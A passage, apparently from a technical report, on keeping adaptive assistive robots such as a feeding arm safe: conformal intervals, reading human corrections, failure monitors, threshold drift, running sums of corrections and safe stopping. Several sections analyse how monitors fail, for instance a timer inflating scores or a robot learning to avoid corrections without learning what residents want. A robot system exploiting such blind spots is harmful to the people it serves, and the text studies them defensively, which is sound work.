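| Steps with expert input, just after the change | about 60% | about 30% |
| Highest share of misses | 40% | 100% |
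| Share of misses later on | 20% | 40% |

ConformalDAgger's extra questions gave it more data on the new goal, and after retraining its policy matched the expert more closely. Part of the difference in the number of questions may be due to the ensemble method's stricter rule, which required both disagreement among three copies and a warning from a separate program that compared the robot with the expert. LazyDAgger asked for even more help than ConformalDAgger.

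When Zhao and colleagues changed the robot's starting position instead of the expert's goal, ConformalDAgger and the ensemble method did about equally well. This fits the pattern in Khan and Šiljak's results, since a new starting position is an unfamiliar input, unlike a new goal. When the goal moved in three smaller steps, the robot asked the expert for more help with ConformalDAgger than with the ensemble method only at the second step.

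The team then tried the method on a real robot arm that had learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes. When the operator switched to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger's requests for help added up to about 35 time steps of human control. It requested help less often when the operator kept to straight strokes. The ensemble method's requests rose only slightly. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger policy produced a clearer zigzag. The ensemble was three samples from a single policy, so the test did not fully evaluate separately trained copies. The operator also changed strategy on cue and answered every request, which makes the change much easier to detect than it would be with most residents.

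A robot can ask for help without asking someone to take control. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that first asks a question in words, and requests a takeover only if none of the actions its policy proposes would do the task. It needed less human intervention than an ensemble method or a setup where a person stepped in at will, although the comparison counted each question as a single step of intervention. If the feeding arm asked "Would you like this bite?", the answer could immediately clarify what the person's stillness means.

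### A long-run average is no promise about the first meal

ConformalDAgger's guarantee says that the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ over time, even if the person keeps changing. It does not say how soon. If the person supplies a label at every step and $g$ is constant, the number of misses in $T$ steps differs from $\alpha T$ by at most

$$\frac{B+g}{g},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible error. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, give this bound for the same kind of update rule. If the feeding arm can be wrong by up to 30 cm and $g$ is 1 cm, the bound is 31. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the interval missed at every one of the first 34 bites, which is more than a whole meal of 20. Only after 3,100 bites, or about 52 days at three such meals a day, does the bound ensure that the share of misses is within one percentage point of the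 target.

ConformalDAgger also resets the interval at the start of each episode of use. If an episode is one meal, corrections made at breakfast do not widen the interval at lunch, although they may change the policy once it is retrained. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work for limited periods, and argue from their experiments that the method is useful.

The average miss rate can also hide repeated misses for one person. If ten residents eat equally often and share one interval, that interval could contain the right action every time for nine of them and never for the tenth, and still meet a target of 10% misses. Each resident needs a separate interval and count of misses.

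Gui and colleagues show that holding the long-run miss rate very close to its target makes the interval less accurate from moment to moment when the person is not changing. With a constant step, the interval moves after every label, so the chance of a miss keeps fluctuating around the target even when the person's behaviour is steady. They consider rules that keep this rate within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target, whatever the person does. If $\beta$ is at most one half, such a rule can still be about as accurate from moment to moment as the standard method for unchanging data, but no rule can achieve both for larger $\beta$.

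A supervisor should therefore not assume that the resident has changed whenever the interval moves. Shrinking the steps over time would make the interval steadier, but the arm would then respond more slowly if the resident changed after six months. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) evaluates updates partly by how far each threshold is from the best one in hindsight. A maker replaying old logs would find this useful as a second measure, because an interval can be right on average but too wide at one meal and too narrow at the next.

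### Keeping more distance when the model fits badly

A robot near a moving person can act on bad predictions before anyone corrects it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small drone that shares a room with someone walking. The drone's model assigns a value $Q(x,u)$ to each movement $u$ the person could make in situation $x$, with higher values for movements that lead more directly to a likely destination. It predicts

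$$P(u \mid x, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the model's confidence. Nearly all the probability goes to the movement with the highest value when $\beta$ is large, and every movement is equally likely when $\beta$ is 0. The drone assigns a probability to each of several values of $\beta$ and updates these probabilities after every observed movement. If the person repeatedly does something unexpected, low values of $\beta$ become more probable, the predictions spread out, and the drone stays further away to keep the risk of collision below a set limit.

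Suppose the resident using the feeding arm can keep their head still or move it forward, left or right. Staying still has a value of 1 and each movement has a value of 0. The chance of a forward movement is 4% with $\beta = 3$ and 25% with $\beta = 0$. After weeks of calm meals, the arm gives 95% probability to $\beta = 3$, so it puts the overall chance of a forward movement at about 5%. Three unexpected movements in a row cut the probability of $\beta = 3$ to 9% and raise the chance of a forward movement to 23%. The arm can then slow down or stop the spoon further from the face.

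Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to simulated drones. When walkers stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the drones' model, the drone that updated its confidence in the model generally kept further away from them than drones with fixed high or low confidence, and it reached its goal sooner. When walkers headed for a destination missing from the model, it kept a similar distance from them as the other drones did but arrived several seconds earlier. When the model was complete, updating confidence made little difference.

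The method assumes that people do not react to the robot, and the recorded walkers could not react to the drone. That assumption is poor for feeding, because a person may pull back if the spoon comes too fast. The method also does not help the resident who cannot lean. Stillness fits the arm's model of movement, so the arm's confidence in that model stays high, and keeping the spoon further away would not feed the resident. The method is most useful for setting the head speed that the safety filter assumes for a resident who sometimes has spasms.

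### Corrections that no known objective explains

A correction can show that the robot's list of possible wishes is incomplete. Suppose a feeding arm's list contains only the height of the spoon, and a carer keeps pushing the spoon up and to the left because the resident can turn only that way. If the arm treats every correction as being about something on its list, it will infer that the resident wants the spoon higher.

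Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for wasted effort. The robot compares the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have had the same effect on everything on the list. Its confidence that the list explains the push is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)},$$

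where $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push and $\lambda$ is the weight the model gives to effort. A push of 3 units up and 4 to the left has a squared size of 25. Since 3 units straight up would have raised the spoon as much, the smallest squared size is 9 and the difference is 16. For a push of 3 units up and 0.5 to the left, the difference is only 0.25, so $\hat\beta$ is 64 times larger. The robot learns less from a correction when $\hat\beta$ is low.

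In one study, 12 people physically corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup. In half the tasks, the researchers left the feature that people were correcting, such as the cup's angle, off the robot's list of features. In those tasks, the method reduced unintended learning and brought the robot's movements closer to the intended ones. When the feature was on the list, the method did not differ significantly from ordinary learning.

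The robot can still misread a person when two preferences usually go together. In a separate test, people guided the cup away from themselves, and some of their paths also avoided a laptop. The robot's list of possible preferences included distance from the laptop but not from the person, so it confidently attributed those paths to the laptop. A longer list can make such mistakes harder to detect, because almost any single correction will match some item on it.

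Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could either dismiss corrections it cannot explain or stop and ask. Dismissing them seems unwise for a feeding arm because it would learn least from the people it fits worst. A resident with a tremor pushes inefficiently even when what they want is on the arm's list, and someone unlike the training group is more likely to want something that is missing from it. Stopping to ask is better here, and the arm should also save the correction for a person to review.

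The later paper *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers what a robot can ask when demonstrations leave it unclear whether a feature on its list matters. If a teacher always holds a cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, the distance may not matter to the teacher, or the teacher may have been concentrating on the cup. More unguided demonstrations may not resolve this, so the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

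The researchers tested such requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. They scored what the robot learned on a scale where the full range of possible performance is 1. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, fell by 0.018 when it asked for demonstrations without guidance, and fell by 0.016 when it first showed people what it would do. These effects are small, and the robot always named the right feature, whereas a real system would sometimes name the wrong one. But the result suggests that carers may not work out what the arm has misunderstood just by watching it.

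A person has to teach the robot any feature it is missing. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) builds on a method in which the person moves the robot from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to well clear of it. The new version also lets the person move an object while the robot's path stays the same. This is less ambiguous than pushing the robot, because only the object changes.

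### People who rarely correct the robot

ConformalDAgger and the two methods for interpreting corrections need the person to act. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene as depending on what the person expects the robot to do and on the effort of intervening. A resident may therefore not intervene because the arm is doing well, because they did not expect the spoon to move away, or because reaching for the controls is exhausting.

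Suppose a supervisor thinks there is an even chance that a new resident is unhappy with the arm. A satisfied resident never corrects it, and an unhappy one corrects each bite with probability $r$. After $n$ bites without a correction, the chance that the resident is unhappy is

$$\frac{(1-r)^n}{1+(1-r)^n}.$$

For a resident who corrects one bad bite in five ($r = 0.2$), a meal of 20 bites with no corrections lowers this probability from 50% to about 1%. For a resident who can correct only one bad bite in a hundred, the same meal lowers it to 45%. If the resident cannot correct the arm at all, it stays at 50% however many meals pass.

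The faults that people correct may also be unrepresentative of the faults that occur. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote robot control supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. The arm that smoothly withdraws the spoon never stalls, so people may not correct it. Corrections are also not always reliable labels. By the study's measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of them. Corrections also depend on who makes them. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) builds separate models of novice and expert operators, partly because the two groups place the robot's next target at different distances from it.

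Selective labels can make ConformalDAgger's interval too narrow. Suppose people supply labels for a share $r_1$ of misses and a share $r_0$ of hits, while the update uses the same $p$ for both. The interval settles when widening and narrowing balance, at a true share of misses of

$$m = \frac{r_0\,\alpha}{r_0\,\alpha + r_1(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose a resident can nudge the spoon the last centimetre but can rarely pull it back from 10 cm away, and labels 20% of hits and 2% of misses. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the interval misses 53% of the time. But misses make up only 10% of the labels in the log, so a supervisor who checks the log will think the interval meets its target exactly.

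A person who adjusts to the robot, like the exoskeleton wearer who takes shorter strides, also makes the robot's predictions look more accurate. A resident who has learned that the robot withdraws the spoon after three seconds may stop trying to open their mouth in time. A robot that learns to avoid corrections has not necessarily learned what the person wants. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that avoiding corrections does not identify a single correct behaviour.

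The arm can avoid part of this problem by choosing for itself when to ask. In the whiteboard test, the interface prompted the operator at random with 20% probability, so $p$ was known and did not depend on whether the robot was doing well. A feeding arm could do the same at one randomly chosen bite in 20, or about once a meal, however confident it is. It would hold the spoon near the lips for a full minute instead of withdrawing, while a carer watched for any sign of interest or refusal. The carer would also need to record when the resident gave no clear answer, because an arm that counts those bites as refusals would still have the original problem.

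## Detecting task failures and slow changes in behaviour

If the feeding arm checks its reading of the resident at only one bite in 20, the other 19 go unchecked. A *failure monitor* is a program that watches a running policy and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It covers every bite and, unlike prediction intervals calibrated on a person's corrections, works even if the resident never corrects the arm. But it evaluates one attempt at a time, so it can miss a policy that gets slightly worse each week. To detect that decline, a supervisor has to compare behaviour across updates and weeks.

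### How failure monitors work

A monitor scores each moment of a robot's attempt at a task, and the score should be higher when the attempt is going wrong. Researchers calculate this score in five main ways.

One is to measure how far the robot's current view is from earlier ones. A network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, $c$. If $\mu$ is the average of these lists over earlier successful attempts and $\Sigma$ describes how they varied, the score can be

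$$d(c) = \sqrt{(c-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(c-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a change in something that rarely varied before. A new tablecloth or a resident slumped in the chair raises the score. A hungry resident who sits still doesn't raise it, because sitting still is common in the robot arm's earlier data.

Another way is to compare the robot's successive plans. Many policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so the old and new plans partly overlap. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses the overlap in a monitor called Sentinel. Its score after $j$ rounds of replanning is

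$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D(P_{i-1}, P_i),$$

where $P_{i-1}$ and $P_i$ are the old and new distributions of movements for the moments both plans cover, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The monitor samples many plans each time. With only one, a policy that can pass a cup on either side might look erratic just because one sample went left and the next went right.

Comparing successive plans gives a high score to an arm that wavers between offering the spoon and withdrawing it, but not to one that withdraws it smoothly. Sentinel therefore also sends video to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed in a consistent way, comparing plans alone caught 44% of failures, and the two methods together caught 93%. With a real robot pushing a chair, the combined methods raised an alarm in all ten failed attempts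 and in one of ten successful ones. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to catch a failure during a single bite.

A monitor can also sample several plans at the same moment and measure how much they vary. Wide variation may mean that the policy is unreliable there, or only that several plans would work. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, separate these cases by comparing two copies of a policy that they fine-tuned separately. A flow-based policy starts from random numbers and turns them into a plan in small steps, and at each step a network gives the direction of change, $v$. The score, called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), is roughly

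$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{s}{1-s}\,\big\lVert v^{(1)}_s - v^{(2)}_s\big\rVert^2,$$

averaged over random starting points. Here $N$ is the number of steps and $s$ runs from 0 towards 1 as the plan takes shape, so late differences count most. If both copies have learned that the cup can be passed on either side, their directions agree and the score stays low. It also stays low if both have learned the same mistake, as with any ensemble.

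Classifiers learn from attempts that people have marked as successes or failures. Their input is usually the policy's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way from image to action. The difficulty is that people mark whole attempts. A robot that drops a carrot at the last moment did everything before that correctly, and a classifier that treats every moment of the attempt as a failure learns from many wrong labels. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compare only the highest scores. For a failed attempt $f$ and a successful attempt $g$, the main part of their loss is

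$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s^{f}_t + \max_t s^{g}_t\Big),$$

where $s_t$ is the score at time $t$. The loss reaches zero once the failed attempt's peak exceeds the successful one's by the margin $m$. A further term looks for the sharpest rise in a failed attempt's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. The classifier can then learn roughly when failures begin, although nobody marked the moment.

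*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast of what the next action will cause. A detector compresses the camera images into a short summary, which it converts into a risk between 0 and 1. A predictor uses the current summary and the next planned movements to estimate what the summary will be afterwards. The same detector scores this estimate, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is too high. A feeding arm could use this to stop before the spoon knocks over a glass, while everything still looks normal. But the monitor learns what counts as failure from people's labels. If someone marked the arm's withdrawals from a motionless resident as successes, the monitor could forecast the next withdrawal perfectly and raise no alarm.

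### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Developers usually set the alarm threshold using successful runs, which are safer to collect than failures. Suppose the maker of the feeding arm records the highest score in each of 19 successful bites and sets the threshold at the highest of the 19. If the next successful bite is of the same kind, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20, or 5%.

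With $n$ successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, or about 9% for ten runs. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of runs the maker might have collected. For one particular set of 19 runs, the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. The method does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

Scores can rise and fall during a normal attempt, for example as the spoon nears the face, so Liu and colleagues let the threshold vary over time. If the threshold depends on elapsed seconds, it can be wrong for a slow eater. When a resident takes ten seconds to open their mouth, the monitor compares the score from the start of the bite with a threshold meant for the end.

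### Current performance

Most of these studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. A monitor that raises alarms at random scores 50%. ReAP averaged 80% both across four simulated settings and across three tasks on a real robot, where it ranged from 71% for folding cloth to 90% for stacking plates. When Liu and colleagues gave its predictor movements from a different run of the same task, the predictor's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so the forecast depends on the planned action.

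Unfamiliar tasks are harder for most monitors. Park and colleagues tested theirs on a real robot arm, with some tasks that it had trained on and some that it had not:

| Monitor | Cubes, familiar tasks | Cubes, unfamiliar tasks | Kitchen, familiar tasks | Kitchen, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68% | 68% | 78% | 63% |
| LogpZO, a learned novelty detector | 70% | 66% | 90% | 84% |
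| SAFE-MLP, an earlier classifier | 99% | 80% | 78% | 88% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 97% | 91% | 97% | 97% |

SAFE-MLP scored almost perfectly on familiar cube tasks but much lower on unfamiliar ones. Hide-and-Seek's score dropped much less on these tasks, but in a simulated benchmark it fell from 86% to 71%. These figures are averages over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs, which would be a high rate for someone eating with a robot's help.

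How a monitor handles unfamiliar but harmless situations matters especially for an adapting robot, because almost every new resident presents one. Römer and colleagues tested VFD partly in scenes with new objects or camera positions. When the policy succeeded anyway, VFD correctly raised no alarm 81% of the time, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for another novelty detector, based on random network distillation. VFD's balanced accuracy was 72%, eight percentage points above the best alternative.

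Tests on real robots are often small. The best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 11 failures at a stove and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. The alarm typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. All the robots in these tests handled objects, so the results are weak evidence of how well the monitors would work when a robot is feeding a person.

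### How elapsed time can inflate a monitor's score

In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until time runs out. A timer can therefore appear to be an excellent failure monitor. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a timer with no sensors by the same procedure as FIPER, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images and variation among sampled actions. The timer matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. On one of them, pushing a T-shaped block, the timer scored 97% and FIPER scored 71%. In a separate test with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ended raised the timer's score from 50% to 96.5%.

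However, the timer's alarms come late, and it never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that gives less credit for later alarms. Developers can check for the problem by comparing only runs that are still going at the same moment, when a timer scores exactly 50%. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER scored between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough runs left to compare. FIPER therefore detected some signs of failure, but far fewer than its full scores suggested.

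For the feeding arm, a monitor that mostly measures time would raise the alarm for whoever eats slowest. A timer could still be useful if it were openly labelled as one. If it called a carer whenever two minutes passed without a completed bite, it would detect the arm withdrawing from a hungry, motionless resident, a failure that all five kinds of monitor can miss.

### Why most alarms can be false

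Failures are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 feeding attempts, 50 of them fail, and the monitor detects 80% of failures. That gives 40 true alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how often the monitor stays silent during the 950 good attempts:

| Silent on good attempts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
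|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (VFD) | 40 | about 180 | 18% |
| 58% (logpZO) | 40 | 399 | 9% |
| 54% (random network distillation) | 40 | 437 | 8% |

At 60 bites a day, one resident makes 1,000 attempts in about 17 days, so even the best of the three would give about 11 false alarms a day. The assumed 80% detection rate is probably generous. VFD's balanced accuracy of 72% implies that it detected about 63% of failures, if that figure and the 81% cover the same runs. But the tests deliberately included unfamiliar scenes, and an arm in a familiar room might cause fewer false alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could give false alarms in only about 4% of good attempts.

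Whether a monitor is worth using also depends on what happens after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which acting on alarms still pays. Their formula has the form

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{C},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ is the share of failures detected, $S$ is the saving when a detected failure is stopped early, and $C$ is the cost of interrupting a good attempt. In their simulations, an alarm made the robot stop, reset and start again, and they assumed that a reset cost as much as ten typical successful attempts. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could then afford false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of good attempts. Real monitors did worse than that. One that they had tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate reached 7% on new runs, and another reached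 26.5%.

A feeding arm can respond less disruptively, by pausing while a carer looks over. Suppose a missed bite is ten times as bad as an unnecessary look. If 5% of attempts fail and the monitor detects 80% of those failures, the break-even false-alarm rate $f^*$ is 42%. A monitor that raises no alarm on 81% of good attempts is then clearly worth having, while one that raises no alarm on 58% only breaks even. This assumes that carers keep responding after many false alarms.

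Some alarms also come too late for the robot to recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed runs of one policy from many points along the way. They found only 14 runs with a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded by simply carrying on. Allowing a scripted retreat before trying again raised the number to 34. Without the retreat, every monitor they tested gave its alarm after the last such point in more than half of those 14 runs. Alarms at random times would often have been late too, because the chance to recover tended to end early.

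### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold set before release is calibrated to the policy as it was then. Suppose the scores of successful bites follow a bell curve and the threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If the arm learns to move more slowly for one resident and all the scores rise by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 13%, and if they rise by one standard deviation, it becomes 26%. This can happen even if the arm is feeding the resident better than before. The maker can restore the 5% rate by recording new successful bites and resetting the threshold.

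Adaptation can also make a failure classifier less accurate in a way that a new threshold cannot fix. A classifier that reads the policy's internal features is trained on what they meant in the old policy. After an update, it may no longer score failing runs higher than successful ones, and moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. Before a change of task and policy version, a failing run had a 62% chance of scoring higher than a successful run of the same task. Afterwards the chance was 53.6%, where random scoring would give 50%. For one of the four policies the chance did not fall, but it had started at only 58%. Each switch changed the task as well as the policy's weights, so a nightly update on one resident's meals might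 do less harm.

As a remedy, Jadhav and colleagues keep most of the monitor fixed and refit its last layer after every run, using the outcome. Refitting made no difference in the first ten runs after a switch. By runs 21 to 30, a failing run had a 71% chance of scoring higher than a successful one, compared with 51% under the unchanged monitor. Before any switch, the refitted monitor did worse, averaging 56% against 62% for the unchanged one. All these results come from replayed recordings, not from a monitor running live.

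This method updates its threshold only after successful runs, because an alarm can be false only if the run succeeds. In a simulated test, this rule kept false alarms at 8% and caught 94% of failures by the end of the run. When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after every run instead, the high scores of failing runs pushed it up, so false alarms fell to 0.5% but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. When the lighting and the objects changed together, the first rule still produced false alarms in 19% to 37% of successful runs.

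The method depends on someone recording how each run ended. If the feeding arm records the outcome itself and counts every withdrawal from a motionless resident as the proper end of a meal, the monitor will learn to classify those withdrawals as successes.

### When one resident gets most of the false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% is an average over everyone whose runs were used to set the threshold. Suppose ten residents eat equally often, and the monitor gives false alarms on 1% of successful bites for nine of them and 41% for the tenth. The average is 5%, but the tenth resident gets 82% of the false alarms. This is most likely to happen to someone who differs from the training group, such as a resident with a tremor or a very slow bite, because their successful bites look unusual.

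The alarms interrupt that resident's meals and may lead staff to ignore the monitor or switch it off for the person it was most likely to help. The maker can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each resident. Nineteen successful bites are enough in principle to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, and one meal may supply them. But bites from one meal resemble each other, so it is better to collect them over several days.

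### Probe tests after each update

A policy can drift even when no single attempt looks like a failure. To detect this, the maker can run the same kind of probe test that an update gate uses, but measure how much each new version's actions have changed instead of passing or rejecting the update.

Training is partly random, so some change is inevitable, and the maker needs to know how much two versions differ when they learn from identical data. Suppose the maker trains last night's update twice, changing only the random seed, and the two versions place the spoon 0.9 cm apart on average. If the next update moves the spoon by 1.0 cm, that could easily be chance, but a 2.5 cm change probably means the arm has learned something from the new meals. A single pair of training runs gives only a rough estimate of the random variation, while five runs give ten pairs to compare. The maker should look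 at the situations that changed most as well as the average.

Differences that are small on recorded data can be large on a real robot, as in Cowling's tests, so the maker should also run some probes to completion with a real arm and a test dummy.

If the arm keeps a separate add-on, estimate or set of notes for each resident, the probes have to run with each one loaded. For 40 residents and 200 situations, that means 8,000 policy calls. Liu and colleagues measured 67 milliseconds per call for one large policy on a data-centre processor. At that speed, all the calls would take about nine minutes. The probe set should include moments from each resident's own meals, such as when the resident who cannot lean is hungry but sitting still, each with a carer's note of what the arm should do. Probe tests still cannot detect changes in the residents themselves, because the recorded situations stay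 the same.

### A running sum of corrections

Changes in the residents may affect how often people correct the robot arm. Suppose a carer logs 100 bites a week with one resident, and six corrections a week is normal. The weekly count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If an alarm checked each week separately and was set three standard deviations above normal, it would go off only at 14 or more corrections.

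A running sum can detect smaller rises if they last. Let $x_t$ be the number of corrections in week $t$. The sum starts at zero and follows

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 7.5),$$

with an alarm when it exceeds 10. The allowance of 7.5 is halfway between the normal six and nine, the rate that the supervisor wants to detect. In a normal week the sum usually shrinks or stays at zero.

| Week | Corrections per 100 bites | Difference from 7.5 | Running sum |
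|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.5 | 12 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in week five, although no week had as many as 14 corrections. If the true rate stayed at six corrections a week and corrections were independent, this resident would have a false alarm only once in several years. With a separate sum for each of 40 residents, the home might have a false alarm every two or three months, and more often if corrections cluster in bad meals.

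The alarm does not show whether the policy, the resident or the carer has changed. For example, a new carer may correct the arm more readily. A decrease in corrections can also be a bad sign if the resident has given up, so the supervisor should run a second sum to detect lasting decreases and compare it with how much the resident eats.

### Results by person and group

A maker who oversees many arms may see only their average success rate. Suppose 1,000 residents use the arm, and 50 of them cannot lean. After an update, the success rate rises from 90% to 94% for the other 950 but falls from 80% to 40% for these 50. The fleet average still rises, from 89.5% to 91.3%. A maker who watched only the average would conclude that the update had worked and would keep it.

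The maker should report results for each person and for groups chosen in advance, such as people who cannot lean or who use low wheelchairs. To know who belongs to each group, it has to keep the list of users from the original audit up to date. Testing many people separately also produces chance findings. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate for each person will flag about 50 of the 1,000 residents even when nothing has changed, so people flagged for several weeks in a row deserve attention first.

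Success also needs a measure, such as the weight of the food left on the plate, that does not depend on the arm's own records.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | How fast it reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training observations | Unfamiliar rooms, objects and postures | Mistakes in familiar-looking situations | Under a second |
| Inconsistent successive plans | Wavering and erratic movement | Smooth, consistent mistakes | Seconds |
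| Variation among plans or copies | Situations with little training data | Mistakes that all the copies share | Under a second |
| Classifier on internal features | Failures like those in its training data | New kinds of failure; may go out of date after an update | Seconds |
| Predicted result of the next action | Planned movements that lead to known failures | Outcomes that people wrongly marked as successes | Before the movement |
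| Timer since the last completed bite | A hungry resident whom the arm has stopped feeding | Rough or badly aimed bites that still count as complete | Minutes |
| Probe tests | Changed behaviour in the recorded situations | Other situations; changes in the person | After each update |
| Running sum of corrections per person | Small rises that last | People who cannot correct the arm or have given up | Weeks |
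| Results by person and group | People whom an update serves worse | Groups that nobody has recorded | Days to weeks |

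## Finding the cause of a bad habit and undoing it

Suppose a temporary carer works on the ward for four weeks and often pulls the spoon away early to finish meals faster. The arm learns from this, and the running sum of corrections then sets off alarms for three residents who need more time. The supervisor has to protect the residents, find out what the arm learned and from whom, and undo that learning without losing what other people taught the arm.

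The arm should first stop or move to a safe position, and someone should ask the resident what they want. Often that is enough, because the resident was only resting. Otherwise staff suspend learning and return the arm to an earlier checkpoint, so that residents can eat during the investigation. Then the maker traces the cause, repairs the policy and tests it again. Tracing comes after the other steps because it can take days, and an arm that kept learning in the meantime would change the behaviour the maker is trying to explain.

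### When stopping is dangerous

A feeding robot can nearly always stop safely while its spoon is in the air. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* describes a 2019 robot that stops after an anomaly and moves its arm back to the starting position. While the robot is working, its stop button fills the browser window, so a user with limited hand control can click anywhere in the window to stop it.

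A robot arm can hurt someone by stopping with the spoon in their mouth, because they may be coughing with a hard object between their teeth. Pulling back at once can also hurt them by dragging the spoon against closed teeth. If staff cut the power, an arm without brakes may sag. It is safer for the arm to stop pushing, let its joints move with the person, and withdraw slowly once the mouth opens.

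A force sensor can trigger that response. In *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), a study with 11 able-bodied people, the robot aborted its movement if the force exceeded 3 newtons. This protection depends on the sensor and software working. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a spoon holder that snaps at about 65 newtons without any software. That value comes from the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the face, and a deeper slot lowered it to 45 newtons. Because both values are far above 3 newtons, the holder is a last defence against a blow and does not replace the lower limit.

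A person wearing a leg exoskeleton may fall if it stops. *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users* describes a device that balances for people with paralysed legs and has no stable position to stop in. It suggests either building the device to keep working after a fault or adding an airbag. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* mentions a "graceful collapse" as a way to reduce injuries when the power fails. The emergency stop on *Levio* (2026), a motorised back support, cuts the power, which makes more sense there because the wearer's own legs still carry their weight.

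An arm exoskeleton can also trap its wearer. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged such an accident with volunteers in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In the script, a warehouse worker's exoskeleton lost power during a lift and stiffened, so he could not raise his hands to protect his face from a falling box. The volunteer investigators recommended a fail-safe that prevents the device from freezing under load. The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires an emergency stop to act quickly "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements.

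### Suspending learning and going back

To suspend learning, staff have to stop both the nightly training and any changes to the arm's written notes and settings. The arm should still record corrections, because the maker will need them later.

The supervisor then needs the latest checkpoint from before the habit appeared. The supervisor tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the half that must contain the change, and repeats. With 60 nightly checkpoints, this takes about six tests. The method works if the habit persisted once it appeared. If the habit grew slowly, no sharp boundary exists, and the supervisor has to decide how early a withdrawal must be to count as the habit.

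Returning to an earlier version also discards everything good the arm has learned since. If the fault was already in the released version, going back to it cannot help the resident who cannot lean, so staff should change the setting or feed the resident themselves.

### Showing people an altered demonstration

People often cannot tell why a robot failed just by watching it. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues asked five people to pick out the features that mattered in a simulated robot's task, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many features because they were unsure how each affected the robot, and the other three listed too few because they did not imagine how the scene might vary.

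The team's method shows people an altered demonstration, in which the robot succeeds because one thing in the scene is different. In their example, a robot that learned with ceramic mugs crashes when someone asks for a glass one. The person first demonstrates the right movement. A program then edits the scene until the policy's own actions come close to the person's, using as few edits as possible:

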